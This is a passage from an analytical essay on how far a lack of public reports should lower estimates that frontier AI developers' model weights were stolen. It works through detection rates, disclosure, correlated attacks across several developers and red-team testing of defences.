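The comparison depends on the ranges. If m could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, it would account for 2.9 units, not far short of the prior's 3.8. Values near 0.05 are hard to justify for the public, because incomplete disclosure kept m at 0.45 or above in an earlier example. The worried reader would drop to 5% only if a theft had about a 98% chance of becoming public. Silence would then nearly settle the matter in practice, since the worried reader would be at 5% and the confident reader at about 0.1%.

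### What better detection would buy

For the middle reader, cutting m from 0.8 to 0.1 would lower the probability of theft after silence from 26% to about 4%. The table shows how a developer might reduce m that far, with the thieves' chance of exposing themselves fixed at 9%.

| Change | d | q | m | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 50% | 0.80 | 26% |
| Better detection | 89% | 50% | 0.51 | 18% |
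| Full disclosure | 24% | 100% | 0.69 | 23% |
| Both | 89% | 100% | 0.10 | 4% |

Either change alone helps the public much less than both together. For the developer's own security team, better detection alone lowers the figure from 23% to 4%.

These low figures apply only if no evidence of theft appears. Under the middle reader's assumptions, thieves have stolen weights from 300 of every 1,000 developers. Of those thefts, 60 become public if m is 0.8, and 270 if m is 0.1. A developer that installs the better monitoring should therefore expect a 27% chance of having to announce a theft, which may be one reason to delay it.

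An 89% detection rate would also be hard to reach. In the five-tier example, states account for 64% of the expected thefts, so even a developer that detected every theft by anyone else would have to detect about 83% of the thefts by states. The government agency in the CISA exercise didn't detect the simulated state attacker in five months.

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage. FDD's policy brief *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) says the companies intend to detect such efforts together and report them publicly. If they do, both d and q should rise.

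Other measures mainly lower π. The checks Rinberg and colleagues propose on a model's answers are meant to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, giving the developer time to stop it. If that halved the middle reader's expected number of thefts and left m at 0.8, the probability after silence would be about 14%. This is a bigger improvement than the public gets from better detection alone, and it also means fewer thefts.

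### Several developers

Suppose the middle reader's estimate of 26% (25.5% before rounding) applies to each of five developers. If their cases are independent, the chance that at least one has had a model's weights stolen is 1 − (1 − 0.255)⁵, or about 77%.

They are unlikely to be independent, because the same attackers go after all of them. eSecurity Planet reports that the distillation campaigns American agencies attribute to six Chinese firms targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. This suggests that attackers who want one American model also want the others.

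Developers may share suppliers too. According to David, Uber, Cursor and Notion trace incidents to Fireworks, and the damage spread further at Cursor. A key that Cursor had given Fireworks gave access to a store of records from coding agents, and credentials in those records then led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the Mixpanel breach began with a phishing text message and affected several customers, including OpenAI. No frontier developer is known to have lost its weights in either case, but one might in a break-in at a shared cloud provider.

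Suppose there is a 15% chance that one intruder has taken weights from all five developers, and that otherwise each has a separate 12% chance of theft. Each developer's overall chance of theft is still about 26%, but the chance that at least one has lost a model is 56%. If the only possible thief is a single intruder who robbed either all five or none, that chance falls to 26%. The expected number of developers robbed is about 1.3 in every case, so correlation lowers the chance of any theft but raises the chance that many developers were robbed.

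Because developers share attackers, each developer's silence is also evidence about the others. In the all-or-none case with a prior of 30%, if each of the five thefts had a separate 20% chance of becoming public, there would be a 33% chance that none did, and silence from all five developers would lower the 30% to 12%. If a method that gets past one developer gets past them all, silence lowers it only to 26%. The right figure is probably in between, and sharing information about intruders should move it towards 12%.

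A thief who already has the best model may not bother to steal the second best. That would raise the chance of at least one theft, possibly above 77%. The distillation campaigns suggest that this effect is the weaker of the two, though copying a model by querying it takes little effort, and a state might be more selective about break-ins.

### Inputs that move together

The earlier test, in which the worried reader accepted an m of 0.3, was somewhat artificial. A π of 70% is plausible because of the threat from capable states, and a thief skilled enough to get in is usually good at hiding. A high π will therefore tend to come with a high m.

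Dean expects that the American government would learn of a theft within a month. If so, an official there could start with a 70% probability that the weights were stolen (π) and a 0.1 probability that a theft would have gone undetected (m). If no theft has come to light, the official should lower the 70% estimate to 19%.

The two inputs are also correlated, because a developer with weak security probably has poor monitoring. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be lax, with a π of 50% and an m of 0.95, or careful, with a π of 10% and an m of 0.5. Averaging each input separately gives a π of 30% and an m of 0.725, which produce an estimate of 24%. The correct estimate is 27%, because most thefts happen at lax developers, where they are more likely to stay hidden.

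For these reasons, a range is easier to defend than a single figure. If the middle reader allows π to be anywhere from 15% to 50% and m from 0.6 to 0.95, the estimate ranges from 10% to 49%. The ends of this range combine both low values or both high ones, as we should expect if careful developers are both harder to rob and quicker to notice a theft.

Most of the width of that range comes from uncertainty about π, which the arithmetic can't determine. Tests of the developer's defences could narrow the range. Suppose states make one serious attempt a year, and a red team that can imitate them tries to reach the weights ten times. If we start by treating all success rates as equally plausible, ten failures would put π over two years at about 14%, and six successes out of ten would put it at about 68%. That difference is 2.5 units of log-odds, about four times the effect of moving m between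 0.5 and 0.95.

The red team couldn't tell us whether one attempt a year is the right number. Intelligence agencies may have a better idea, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence.
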